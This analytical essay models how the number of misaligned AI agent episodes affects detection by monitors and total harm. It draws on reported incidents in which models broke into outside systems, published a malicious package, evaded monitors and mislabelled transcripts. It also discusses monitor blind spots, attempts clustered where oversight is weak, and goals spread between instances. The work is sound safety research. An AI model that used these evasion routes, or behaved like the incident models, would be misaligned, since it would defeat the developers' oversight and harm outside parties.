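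The 2026 incidents fell outside the pilot data. All seven runs took place in an outside partner's hacking exercises, and Anthropic's main monitoring didn't cover most evaluations, according to the April update. One of the runs dates from January, three months before the update, but Anthropic found it only in August, so the dangerous conditions already existed in transcripts that nobody had read. The company has since extended its monitoring to most other internal use of its frontier agents, according to its *Improving our alignment and security efforts*.

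Mowshowitz agrees that pilot use is valuable if the company monitors it properly, but doubts that Anthropic would notice a problem, since it missed the break-ins until events at OpenAI prompted a search. The Institute for Security and Technology's *What Anthropic’s Mythos Preview Tells Us About AI Loss of Control Risk* notes that the model's worst behaviour emerged only after its 24-hour review, and concludes that testing before release is still necessary but can't be the main means of control.

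### What a report would need to state

For each trigger it has tested, a developer could publish the exposure, the conditional rate and the dates of the traffic used to measure exposure. Suppose a report stated that 0.4% of agent episodes between 1 and 14 March involved a task that the agent couldn't complete as specified, and that agents broke their limits in 3% of such episodes in testing. Readers could calculate an average of 120 bad episodes per million. If the report added that exposure reached 6% on the day a test server failed, the figure for such a day would be 1,800 per million.

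The sample's dates would show which events, tools and prompts it could have contained. A list of the developer's changes since then would show where the exposure figure no longer applied. The conditional rate should be reported with the number of different situations it came from, because 1,000 runs of one scenario are much weaker evidence than ten runs each of 100 scenarios.

Anthropic's new tests don't measure exposure, meaning how often the conditions behind most of its incidents arise, but the company already has the data to find it. Its search of 481 million transcripts picked out 9.2 million with signs of internet access. Anthropic could count how many of those also involved a task that the model couldn't finish. Dividing the number of bad runs by that count would give a conditional rate for real systems, which the company now has only for simulations.

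## Are many misaligned episodes easier to catch than one?

No test before release will expose every trigger, so developers also rely on catching misbehaviour while a model is in use. Many bad episodes could be easier to catch than one, because a monitor that misses the first may detect a later one, and a single detection may be enough to make the developer look for the rest. Anthropic used this argument in April to support its view that Mythos Preview posed little risk. It argued that if the model ever tried to do serious harm, it would probably try more than once, and the company's monitoring would probably detect at least one attempt.

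### The chance of exactly one attack

As described earlier, Anthropic assumes that a model takes each of its n good opportunities to attack with the same probability p, independently of the others. A single attack could fall on any of them, so the chance of exactly one is

np(1 − p)^(n−1)

If p is very small, the model probably never attacks, and if p is large, it probably attacks several times. The chance of exactly one attack peaks in between, where the derivative with respect to p, n(1 − p)^(n−2)(1 − np), is zero. That happens at p = 1/n, and the peak is (1 − 1/n)^(n−1). For any p, then, the chance that the model either never attacks or attacks at least twice is at least

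1 − (1 − 1/n)^(n−1)

That is 56% with three opportunities, 61% with ten and about 63% with a hundred or more. (Anthropic's footnote gives the right percentages but leaves out the leading "1 −" in the formula.)

To maximize its chance of attacking exactly once, a model would set p to 1/n, which requires a good estimate of n, the total number of opportunities its instances will get. Anthropic doubts that Mythos Preview could do this. Anthropic tested whether models could take a harmless action at a chosen low rate. Claude Opus 4.5 and 4.6 could do so when the prompt supplied an obvious source of randomness or spelled out a method, and Mythos Preview did worse. In more realistic settings without such help, every model's rate fell to zero.

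The bound is weaker than it looks, because "never or at least twice" includes the models that never attack. With many opportunities and p = 1/n, the chances are 37% for no attack, 37% for exactly one and 26% for two or more. So among models that attack at all, 58% would attack only once. The chance of a second attack depends on the expected number, np:

| Expected attacks (np) | Chance of any attack | Chance of another, if there is one |
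|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 9.5% | 5% |
| 1 | 63% | 42% |
| 2 | 86% | 69% |
| 3 | 95% | 84% |
| 5 | 99% | 97% |

The expected number of attacks must be above about 1.3 for a second attack to be more likely than not. Anthropic's argument therefore works better the more often ordinary work triggers the misbehaviour.

The 2026 incidents only partly support the idea that many misaligned episodes are easier to catch than one. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) examines 43 runs at AISI, in nine of which Mythos 5 overstepped its limits. If each run had a 21% chance of going wrong, the chance of no more than one bad run would have been about one in 2,000. But in three of Anthropic's own four incidents, the model broke into outside systems in a single run, and the search of 481 million transcripts found no second case as severe. Those models may have met the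 dangerous conditions only a few times.

Lone attacks matter much less if the monitoring is good enough to catch most of them. Suppose it catches each attack with probability d, independently of the rest, and that the model has many opportunities. The chance that the model attacks and nobody catches any of it is the chance of no caught attack minus the chance of no attack:

e^(−npd) − e^(−np)

If each attack has a 90% chance of being caught, the chance that the model attacks and is never caught is at most 4%, however often it attacks. The maximum is 13% if each attack has a 70% chance of being caught, and 25% if it has a 50% chance. On these assumptions, a developer can limit the chance of missing every attack without knowing how often the model attacks.

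### How good the monitoring has to be

If k attempts happen, the chance of catching at least one is

1 − (1 − d)^k

Here d covers every step from the attempt to someone recognising it. The monitor has to read the episode and flag it, the second-stage filter has to let the flag through, and a person has to understand what it shows.

Anthropic's April update gives figures for some of these steps. One of its two main monitors flagged 87% of the cases in a difficult benchmark of misbehaviour, and the second stage forwarded four of five staged transcripts. If both figures carried over to real attempts, d would be about 70%. When researchers placed the benchmark cases inside very long stretches of harmless work, the monitor flagged only 32%, which would make d about 26%. Anthropic considers this test less realistic because its monitor reads a long transcript several times. The other main monitor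 reads only a 5% sample of some kinds of traffic. A METR staff member who spent three weeks attacking the monitoring found one strategy that got past it nearly every time.

| Source of the figure | One attempt | Two | Five | Twenty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Difficult benchmark | 70% | 91% | 99.8% | nearly 100% |
| Same cases in very long transcripts | 26% | 45% | 77% | 99.7% |
| Traffic sampled at 5%, if the monitor flags every attempt it reads | 5% | 10% | 23% | 64% |
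| METR's best attack strategy | about 0 | about 0 | about 0 | about 0 |

Repetition quickly makes up for a mediocre monitor and slowly makes up for a 5% sample, but it doesn't help against an attack the monitor never recognises. Anthropic thinks its models are unlikely to find METR's strategy unaided. The monitor caught 14 of 15 attacks that models wrote with varying amounts of information about that strategy.

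Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) makes this argument in four claims about reversible harm from use inside the company. A model that attacks will probably do so several times, many of the attempts will happen where the monitoring can see them, the monitoring will catch at least one, and staff will then limit the damage. If each claim had a 90% chance of being true given the ones before it, there would be a 66% chance that all four were true. In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) describe their outside review for METR as relatively lightweight and based only on Anthropic's internal version of the report.

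Mowshowitz doubts that a serious attempt would stand out from the misconduct that Anthropic already detects and tolerates. OpenAI's experience supports this worry, since the staff who handled the June alert about agents' messages saw no need to stop the test. Anthropic says it is less likely to investigate failures that are rare and have no clear path to a major incident, and that it hasn't evaluated how well its follow-up investigations work. Having more episodes may help in a way that the formula leaves out, since ten similar flags in a week could prompt an inquiry that one would not.

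METR's *Documented AI Agent Incidents* gives some reason for optimism. In five of its 44 incidents, the agent took steps that could have fooled the user even on closer review, but no agent effectively disabled a monitor or erased evidence from its logs. METR concludes that routine monitoring could have caught all of them, if somebody had applied it. However, an agent that erased its logs would be much less likely to appear on such a list.

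### Many attempts at once

Everything so far ignores time. The two deployments compared earlier both average one bad episode a day. In one, the bad episodes happen independently. In the other, about 1,000 happen on a single day, and nearly every other day has none. Suppose monitoring catches 70% of bad episodes and staff need three days after the first catch to remove the cause. Three days is a realistic delay. By Mowshowitz's account, Anthropic took that long to discover, by reading the notebook by hand, that Claude had been declining part of a safety experiment.

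About four or five bad episodes happen before the fix in the first deployment, while all 1,000 happen in the second. Monitoring would almost certainly detect the bad day, with about 700 catches arriving together, whereas a single bad episode in the first deployment has a 30% chance of going undetected. The shared trigger therefore makes the problem much easier to notice but leaves the developer almost no chance to prevent it.

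Late discovery may be tolerable if staff can undo the damage. They can restore deleted files, revert code and search the logs for similar actions, and a conspicuous cluster helps them know what to search for. But these steps can't recover data that has left the company. Anthropic acknowledges in the April update that after-the-fact monitoring is unsuitable for irreversible actions, and the August report makes separate arguments for the reversible and irreversible cases.

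To prevent irreversible harm, a developer needs a safeguard that blocks the action before it takes effect, and more attempts make it more likely that one gets through. If the safeguard stops each attempt independently with probability b, the chance that at least one of k attempts succeeds is 1 − b^k. With b at 99%, 100 simultaneous attempts have a 63% chance of producing at least one success. If the attempts came one at a time, and staff removed the cause as soon as the safeguard stopped one, the chance of any success would be 1%, because the first attempt would have to get through.

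Anthropic's blocking safeguards have improved over the year. In April, it had not tested its sandboxes and blocking classifiers against the most serious risks, and thought that Mythos Preview could probably bypass at least one of them. After the break-ins, Anthropic reported that its new live monitors, which can stop an action before it happens, reliably caught the behaviour in the transcripts. The classifiers that restrict Claude Code when it works without asking permission would have blocked two of the three incidents that Anthropic studied in depth. These results are on known cases, and Mowshowitz remains unconvinced that the company could reliably stop a future model from copying itself out of its systems.

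### When monitors miss the same thing

The detection formula assumes that the monitor has an independent chance of catching each attempt. If the attempts share a trigger, they may also share whatever makes the monitor miss them.

Suppose that monitoring catches 70% of attempts on average, but its success depends on what triggers them. For 80% of triggers, it catches each attempt with probability 87.5%, and for the other 20% it catches none. If the chances were independent, the probability of catching at least one of five attempts would be 99.8%. If all five share a trigger, it is only about 80%, and further attempts can't raise it above that. The correlation ρ limited testing in the same way.

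The offline monitor mentioned earlier, for example, would have missed the Mythos 5 break-in because it accepted the model's written claims about a simulation. Other copies of the model in the same situation would probably reason in much the same way, so a hundred such runs might have got past that monitor as easily as one. The live monitors did catch the behaviour, which is a reason to use monitors that work differently from one another. Anthropic is trying to make the offline ones harder to mislead.

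The second-stage filter could have the same weakness. According to Mowshowitz, the version in the August report cuts false alarms by a factor of about 185, but in two of Anthropic's tests it also discarded most of the real cases. He thinks this is probably acceptable if the filter drops real cases more or less at random, because enough would survive to reveal a problem. He worries that the losses follow a pattern, in which case the filter could discard every episode of a given type of misconduct, however many there were.

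Attempts can also share a gap in coverage. In one case in the August report, an employee whose AI use Anthropic wasn't monitoring gave an agent an open-ended task that involved starting more agents on a computing cluster with very sensitive resources. Because of old instructions, the new agents ran without permission checks or monitoring. Staff found out because an agent deleted other jobs on the cluster, apparently by accident. If those agents had misbehaved in a less disruptive way, running more of them would not have made monitoring more likely to catch it, because none of their work was monitored. Anthropic says its offline monitoring still doesn't cover every employee or all use of such clusters.

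Most monitors are language models, often from the same family as the agents they watch. Anthropic argues that agents can supervise one another if they rarely misbehave and their failures are independent. If an agent and its monitor each go wrong in one episode in a million, independently, both go wrong in one episode in a trillion. But the monitor reads the agent's transcript, including whatever triggered its failure. If reading the trigger gives the monitor a 10% chance of failing too, both go wrong in one episode in ten million, which is 100,000 times as often.

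Anthropic has looked for this kind of joint failure. Its researchers spent tens of hours reading transcripts that its model graders had scored, many of them chosen by methods that didn't depend on the scores. They found few important misses and no sign that a grader had tampered with its scores. Anthropic also ran a few small tests in which a model monitoring another copy of itself had a reason to overlook the copy's misconduct, and saw nothing concerning. It acknowledges that these tests were weak because models wrote the scenarios and did most of the grading.

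### Would anyone notice misalignment spreading?

Contagion should be easier to notice than a shared trigger, because each infected episode has to leave something for the next one to read. Anthropic relies on this when it claims that harmful content couldn't reach hundreds of instances of Mythos Preview over a few days without some employee or monitor coming across it. If each of 300 instances independently had a 1% chance of exposing the content, the chance of discovery would be about 95%.

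Anthropic adds that the first attempt to spread misalignment would probably be clumsy. It might reach too few instances to do harm but still be noticed, or cause misbehaviour that is easy to spot. Models could in principle encode their messages to hide them from a monitor, but recent models struggle to write ciphers that a monitor can't read, and Anthropic saw no sign of encoded reasoning in Mythos Preview's training.

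The 300 chances are not fully independent, since one monitor judging the same text 300 times will mostly give the same result. Employees who come across the text in different files and conversations provide a more varied check, at least while they still read what agents write. The argument also depends on the harmful part being recognisable in the text. Mallen of Redwood Research has a minor, speculative worry that agents could pass on misaligned tendencies through innocent-looking text, but he expects any serious misconduct this caused in current models to be noticeable.

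Mallen's more important objection is that attempts may cluster where they can succeed. The calculations above assume that attempts are equally likely at well-watched and poorly watched opportunities. Suppose that 95% of opportunities are well watched, with a 90% chance of catching an attempt, and 5% are poorly watched, with a 5% chance. If the model attempts at random, three attempts have a 99.7% chance of producing at least one catch. That chance falls to 85% if the model is 20 times as likely to try at a poorly watched opportunity, and to 14% if it tries only at those.

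Anthropic concedes part of this in its April update, which says that a model may be more inclined to misbehave in situations that look like good opportunities. Its evidence that Mythos Preview can't exploit them comes from tests in which the model had to complete a side task without a monitor noticing. Anthropic told the model to be careful and to try only when it was confident of staying hidden. On one set of tasks, the most effective wording of this instruction led the model to attempt a single task, where it stayed hidden about 35% of the time, well above its usual rate. On another set, the same wording made it attempt fewer tasks and succeed less often at those.

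These results suggest that Mythos Preview is poor at choosing when to act, but Anthropic notes that the tests don't closely match the opportunities it worries about. Clustering also doesn't require much skill. An agent that only considers spreading its goals when it happens to have access to a shared server would concentrate its attempts there without weighing the chance of getting caught.

Mallen also points out that catching and blocking early attempts may not prevent later ones from succeeding. If staff caught ten attempts to spread a goal through shared notes, they could close that route, but they would still know little about an attempt to alter the software that serves the model.

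## Does a large number of misaligned episodes add up to a large harm?

Catching an attempt limits its harm, but the total harm also depends on how the harms from separate episodes combine. If K is the number of bad episodes in some period, a shared trigger can raise, lower or not change the expected harm, depending on how harm grows with K.

### Three ways that harm can grow with K

The simplest rule is that total harm is proportional to K, the number of bad episodes. If a bad episode does harm h on average, the expected total is h times the expected value of K. Harm from deleted files and false reports of finished work adds up roughly this way. In the two deployments compared earlier, bad episodes happen independently in case A and about 1,000 at a time on rare days in case B. The expected number is 365 a year in both cases, so the expected harm is also the same under this rule.

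Some harms need only one success. If a model copies its own weights to an outside server, a second copy adds little. Let s be the chance that a given bad episode succeeds. The chance of catastrophe from K independent attempts is then

1 − (1 − s)^K

The chance of catastrophe rises steeply with the first attempts and then levels off, because successes after the first change nothing. Case B makes many of its attempts on a day when one has already succeeded, so its chance of catastrophe is lower than case A's.

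Other harms happen only if K passes a threshold before anyone can respond. Staff who can undo ten destructive actions an hour can handle one a day but not 1,000 in a morning. Clustering raises the risk of these harms. If the threshold is 100 bad episodes in one day, case A essentially never reaches it, while case B reaches it on every bad day.

| Rule | Case A, over a year | Case B, over a year |
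|---|---|---|
| Proportional harm | 365h expected | 365h expected |
| Any one success, s = 1 in 1,000 | 31% chance of catastrophe | 21% |
| Any one success, s = 1 in 100 | 97% | 31% |
| 100 bad episodes in a day | effectively 0 | 31% |

Case B never goes above 31% under any rule, because 69% of its years contain no bad day. If s is one in a million, the "any one success" rule gives about 0.04% in both cases, because even a thousand attempts on one day are very unlikely to produce more than one success.

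Under the threshold rule, the effect of clustering depends on the threshold. If two bad episodes in a day are enough, case A is much worse, because it reaches two on about a quarter of its days. Clustering raises the risk for thresholds from six to about 1,000, but case B rarely reaches 1,100 even on a bad day.

An average harm per episode can also mislead when a few episodes do most of the damage. Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) describes mild cases. Claude exploited a basic software flaw to run commands on a server, submitted a sensitive form on a real website, bypassed a restriction to reach data that required a token or a fee, and used URL shorteners to evade limits on its web-fetching tool. Some of these cases involved US government websites. Anthropic says the cases it has found had minimal real-world impact and were much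 less severe than the break-ins of 2026. The average harm calculated from these cases would be tiny, but one malicious software package could do more harm than all of them combined.

Anthropic's August risk report names eight pathways to catastrophe, and they don't all follow the same rule. A model that copies itself out of the company, or runs unmonitored copies of itself inside it, may need to succeed only once. Broad sandbagging, in which a model quietly underperforms on safety research, would need many weak episodes to matter, so it is closer to the proportional or threshold rule.

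The same report treats total risk as the sum of the expected harm from individual misaligned computations. Mowshowitz accepts this as an accounting identity but doesn't know how to calculate the sum or use it. The sum is hard to calculate when the harm each episode adds depends on how many others there are. For example, 99 bad episodes in a day might do nothing, while 100 cause a disaster.

### The argument from many required steps

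Anthropic argues that most bad episodes will never amount to a catastrophe. A central claim of its August report is that the expected harm from undiscovered severe context-dependent misalignment is low. Anthropic lists what a model would have to get right to cause a catastrophe by any of the eight pathways, and concludes that current models aren't capable enough to do it all. It used a version of this argument in its 2025 pilot risk report, where it was strongly reassured about harms that need long, highly reliable execution while evading detection, and less reassured about other harms.

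The arithmetic behind this is strong. If a plan has m steps and each succeeds independently with probability r, the whole plan succeeds with probability r^m. For a plan of 100 steps:

| Reliability per step | One attempt succeeds | At least one of 1,000 independent attempts succeeds |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 0.003% | 2.6% |
| 95% | 0.6% | 99.7% |
| 99% | 37% | effectively 100% |

Even a thousand attempts will probably all fail at 90% reliability, but they will almost certainly include a success at 95%. So the argument holds for a large deployment only while models are well below the reliability the plan needs, and a modest improvement could quickly close that gap.

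Agents can retry, so a failed step often delays a plan without ending it, which would raise the numbers in the table. But copies of one model share its weaknesses. If a plan contains a step that the model can't do at all, a thousand copies will all stop there, and the third column is far too high.

In *Will AI Harm Us?*, Skorburg (2026) agrees that the gap between what models can do and what they do reliably protects against a sudden AI takeover for now, but doesn't expect the gap to last. Mowshowitz thinks Anthropic's claim is probably true of current models, though he finds the arguments for it weak and mostly an appeal to experience. Anthropic is less confident in this claim than in its matching claim about pervasive misalignment. It lists as a limitation that some context-dependent misalignment may be harder to find and more harmful than it expects.

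The runs behind Anthropic's incidents took up to 34 hours of active work, so a single bad episode can involve long, sustained effort. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes the Mythos 5 run as the most concerning because of the lengths the model went to in publishing its malicious package. When Anthropic edited the transcript to make it clearer that the setting was real, the model acknowledged a greater chance of real harm but still took offensive actions.

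That run doesn't refute the argument, however. Uploading a package gives immediate feedback at each stage, and models do best at that kind of work. A plan to take control of an AI company would also require judging which actions help in the long run and hiding them for weeks.

Taylor (2026), in *Misguided power-seeking*, bases an objection on this unevenness. Models may be very good at tasks with checkable results, such as hacking, and poor at judging whether an action serves a larger plan. A model could then carry out dangerous actions successfully as part of a bid for power that had no plausible chance of working. Taylor expects this danger to arrive before the danger from models that seek power rationally. Because the individual steps cause the harm, showing that the plan will fail does little to reduce the concern. On this view, even hopeless plans do damage in proportion to K, and the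 "any one success" rule may apply to the worst single step.

In *The AI-as-Normal-Technology view of loss-of-control incidents*, Kapoor and Narayanan (2026) read the 2026 evidence optimistically because rogue agents became visible, and drew a fierce public reaction, while they were still bad at hiding their traces and far from causing serious harm. Kapoor and Narayanan reject the assumption that rogue agents are inherently catastrophic and would rather identify specific dangers and defend against each. They consider cyberattack the urgent danger because agents can carry it out by themselves.

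They also concede that they had been too confident that companies would take basic precautions and had underestimated how fast abilities could improve in areas like hacking. The case that most bad episodes are harmless depends partly on models being weak and partly on companies being competent. Hundreds of agents at OpenAI tested both assumptions in July.

### Does an ambitious goal need to arise only once?

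Alex Mallen of Redwood Research thinks counting harmless episodes may miss the danger. In *Risk from fitness-seeking AIs*, he suggests that an ambitious goal "might only need to arise once", because an instance with such a goal has a reason to give it to other instances.

Mallen starts from models that don't have ambitious goals. A fitness-seeker, as he uses the term, is a model that wants to do well in training and tests, or something close to that, such as being deployed. Most of the goals are small and easy to satisfy. He sees several ways for one instance to take up something larger:

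- It could happen by chance.
- A very ambitious or impossible task could invite it, since such a task gives the instance a mandate to have large effects.
- An instance that covers up one failure may have to cover up the cover-up, so that discovery becomes more and more costly to it.
- A model that learned to seek reward may find itself at work where there plainly isn't any, and start to reflect on what it wants.

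Ambitious goals are then more likely to spread than narrow ones. An instance whose goal is a high score on its current task has little reason to influence the goals of later instances, but one with a long-term aim would benefit from more workers, so it may try to recruit them by writing to memory files, chat channels and shared code. It could also launch unmonitored copies of itself and use them to alter the prompts or servers that other instances depend on. Mallen thinks unmonitored copies are especially likely to turn against the developer, since they have already broken the rules and have something to hide.

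Whether one instance is really enough depends on how well the goal spreads. As with the contagion described earlier, the chain can keep growing only if r, the average number of others that each instance passes the goal to, is above 1. Even then it may die out early. If the number varies at random (a Poisson distribution), a chain that starts from one instance survives with probability x, where

x = 1 − e^(−rx)

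That gives 18% when r is 1.1, 58% when r is 1.5 and 80% when r is 2. A goal that spreads easily will probably last even if it arises only once. At r = 1.1, a goal would probably die out the first time, but ten separate starts would have an 86% chance of including one that lasts. This is the "any one success" rule again, with s as the chance that a new goal takes hold. A large K matters because it supplies more starts.

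For a misaligned goal to spread this way, the first instance needs write access to something that many later instances read. What it writes must persuade them without alarming the monitors and staff who see it, and the goal has to survive until it has spread. Redwood Research doubts that current models could do this, but Mallen calls it the most plausible way, "among implausible options", for a model used inside a company to directly cause a catastrophic loss of control.

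Developers also have the advantage that the model starts out mostly well behaved, so they can return it to its starting state, as Redwood Research pointed out in its earlier essay on memory. Wiping or separating memory banks removes a goal stored only in notes, but it wouldn't remove one that had reached the servers, or copies running outside the company.

Mallen argues that the selfishness of fitness-seekers is another obstacle to collusion. Two reward-seeking instances may have the same kind of goal, but each cares about its own score, so one would readily report the other if that earned it a reward. He doubts that this will protect developers indefinitely, because an ambitious instance could promise the others the small rewards they want, and the promise would be credible if that instance looked likely to win.

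The events at OpenAI support part of Mallen's argument, since a goal could pass from one instance to many on the message board. But the argument also requires a goal that lasts beyond the task, and neither the OpenAI events nor Vaid's networks provide one. The goal at OpenAI concerned the score on a test that was still running, and the cheating in Vaid's networks ended when the problem did.

Mallen proposes a direct test of this. Evaluations of AI control, the study of how to keep an untrustworthy model from doing harm, usually let a red team choose every action the model takes. In Mallen's test, the red team would choose only a small, possibly random, share of the actions and try to cause a failure elsewhere, for example by spreading a goal to other instances. The smallest share with which the red team still succeeds would measure how close a single misaligned episode is to being enough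 to cause such a failure.

Researchers disagree about how much of the total danger comes from rare misaligned goals. In *Does most AI x-risk come from mostly-aligned models?*, Rohan Subramani (posting as RohanS, 2026) thinks the chance of an existential catastrophe from misaligned AI is above 10% even if AIs do roughly what developers and users intend on the vast majority of inputs. Owen Cotton-Barratt replies that most of the risk comes from AIs with consistently bad large-scale goals, and that rare bad goals raise the chance of ending up with such AIs. He guesses, without much confidence, that they raise it by a factor of less than two. If so, rare bad goals would account for less than half of that risk.

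The two views are closer than they sound, because in Mallen's account consistent misalignment arises from the rare goal. They differ mostly on how often that happens, which nobody has measured.

### Combination without communication

A shared trigger could produce joint action without a goal spreading from one instance to another. If one input gives a thousand instances of a model the same aim, they may all push in the same direction without knowing that the others exist. No instance has to persuade another, keep a secret for long or carry out a long plan. Each instance therefore needs less capability than in Mallen's argument, but many of them must be in positions that affect the same outcome before anyone removes the trigger.

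The labelling experiment described in the opening section is the best evidence for this. Claude Opus 4.8 mislabelled about three quarters of the transcripts, always in the same direction. A majority vote of nine copies would be wrong about 95% of the time if the copies erred independently, and about three quarters of the time if they always agreed. Every copy was protecting the dispositions of the same future model, so one copy's success served the others' aim.

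That last condition often fails. The four runs in which Claude Opus 4.7 attacked the same real company chose their target without communicating, as this argument predicts. But each run was trying to get the flag for its own test, so one run's success did nothing for the others. Copies that choose the same target also tend to choose the same method, so four attempts may achieve little more than one.

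Harm that consists of many identical acts is therefore the most likely to combine this way. Wrong labels, biased reviews, trades based on one false belief and requests that overload a server all add up without any division of labour, and the threshold rule fits them well. A break-in that needs one agent to find a password, another to find a weakness and a third to write the code doesn't add up this way. The Hugging Face attack was a break-in of this kind, and it depended on the message board.

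A deployment could still meet both conditions at once. A shared trigger would give many agents the same aim, and an ordinary shared folder would let them divide the work. The two effects would reinforce each other, because agents that read a bad note in the folder would already be inclined to agree with it.

### Comparison with a human workforce

A company with a million employees can also expect some of them to steal every year, and it manages this with audits, insurance and divided responsibilities. A large number of misaligned episodes is therefore not, by itself, a reason for special alarm. The relevant difference is that people vary more than AI agents do.

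If a firm has 10,000 employees and one in 1,000 would commit fraud if tempted, an event that tempts everybody produces about ten frauds. Suppose the staff were instead 10,000 copies of one model, with a one-in-1,000 chance that this model always commits fraud when tempted. The expected number of frauds from the same event is still ten, but the firm gets either none or 10,000.

Under the proportional rule, the two workforces are equally dangerous. If each fraud has a 1% chance of ruining the firm, the people have a 9.5% chance of ruining it and the copies a 0.1% chance. If ruin takes 100 frauds at once, the people essentially never cause it, but the copies still have a 0.1% chance of doing so. Real copies are less uniform than this because their contexts and random choices differ, but a company's experience with staff may still be a poor guide to the risk from copies.

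People respond to shared triggers too. Sales staff at the American bank Wells Fargo tried to meet their targets by opening accounts that customers hadn't asked for. But a large workforce usually contains some people who refuse, complain to a regulator or resign. A thousand copies of an AI agent given the same instruction may all go along with it or all object.

The comparison can also make good behaviour look more reassuring than it is. Daniel Kokotajlo, an AI forecaster who joined Subramani's discussion, asked whether human slaves also did what was intended nearly all the time. People under compulsion can obey on almost every task for reasons that would no longer hold if they had a chance to escape. Similarly, a low rate of misconduct among AI agents doesn't show what they would do if a single event gave many of them such a chance on the same day.
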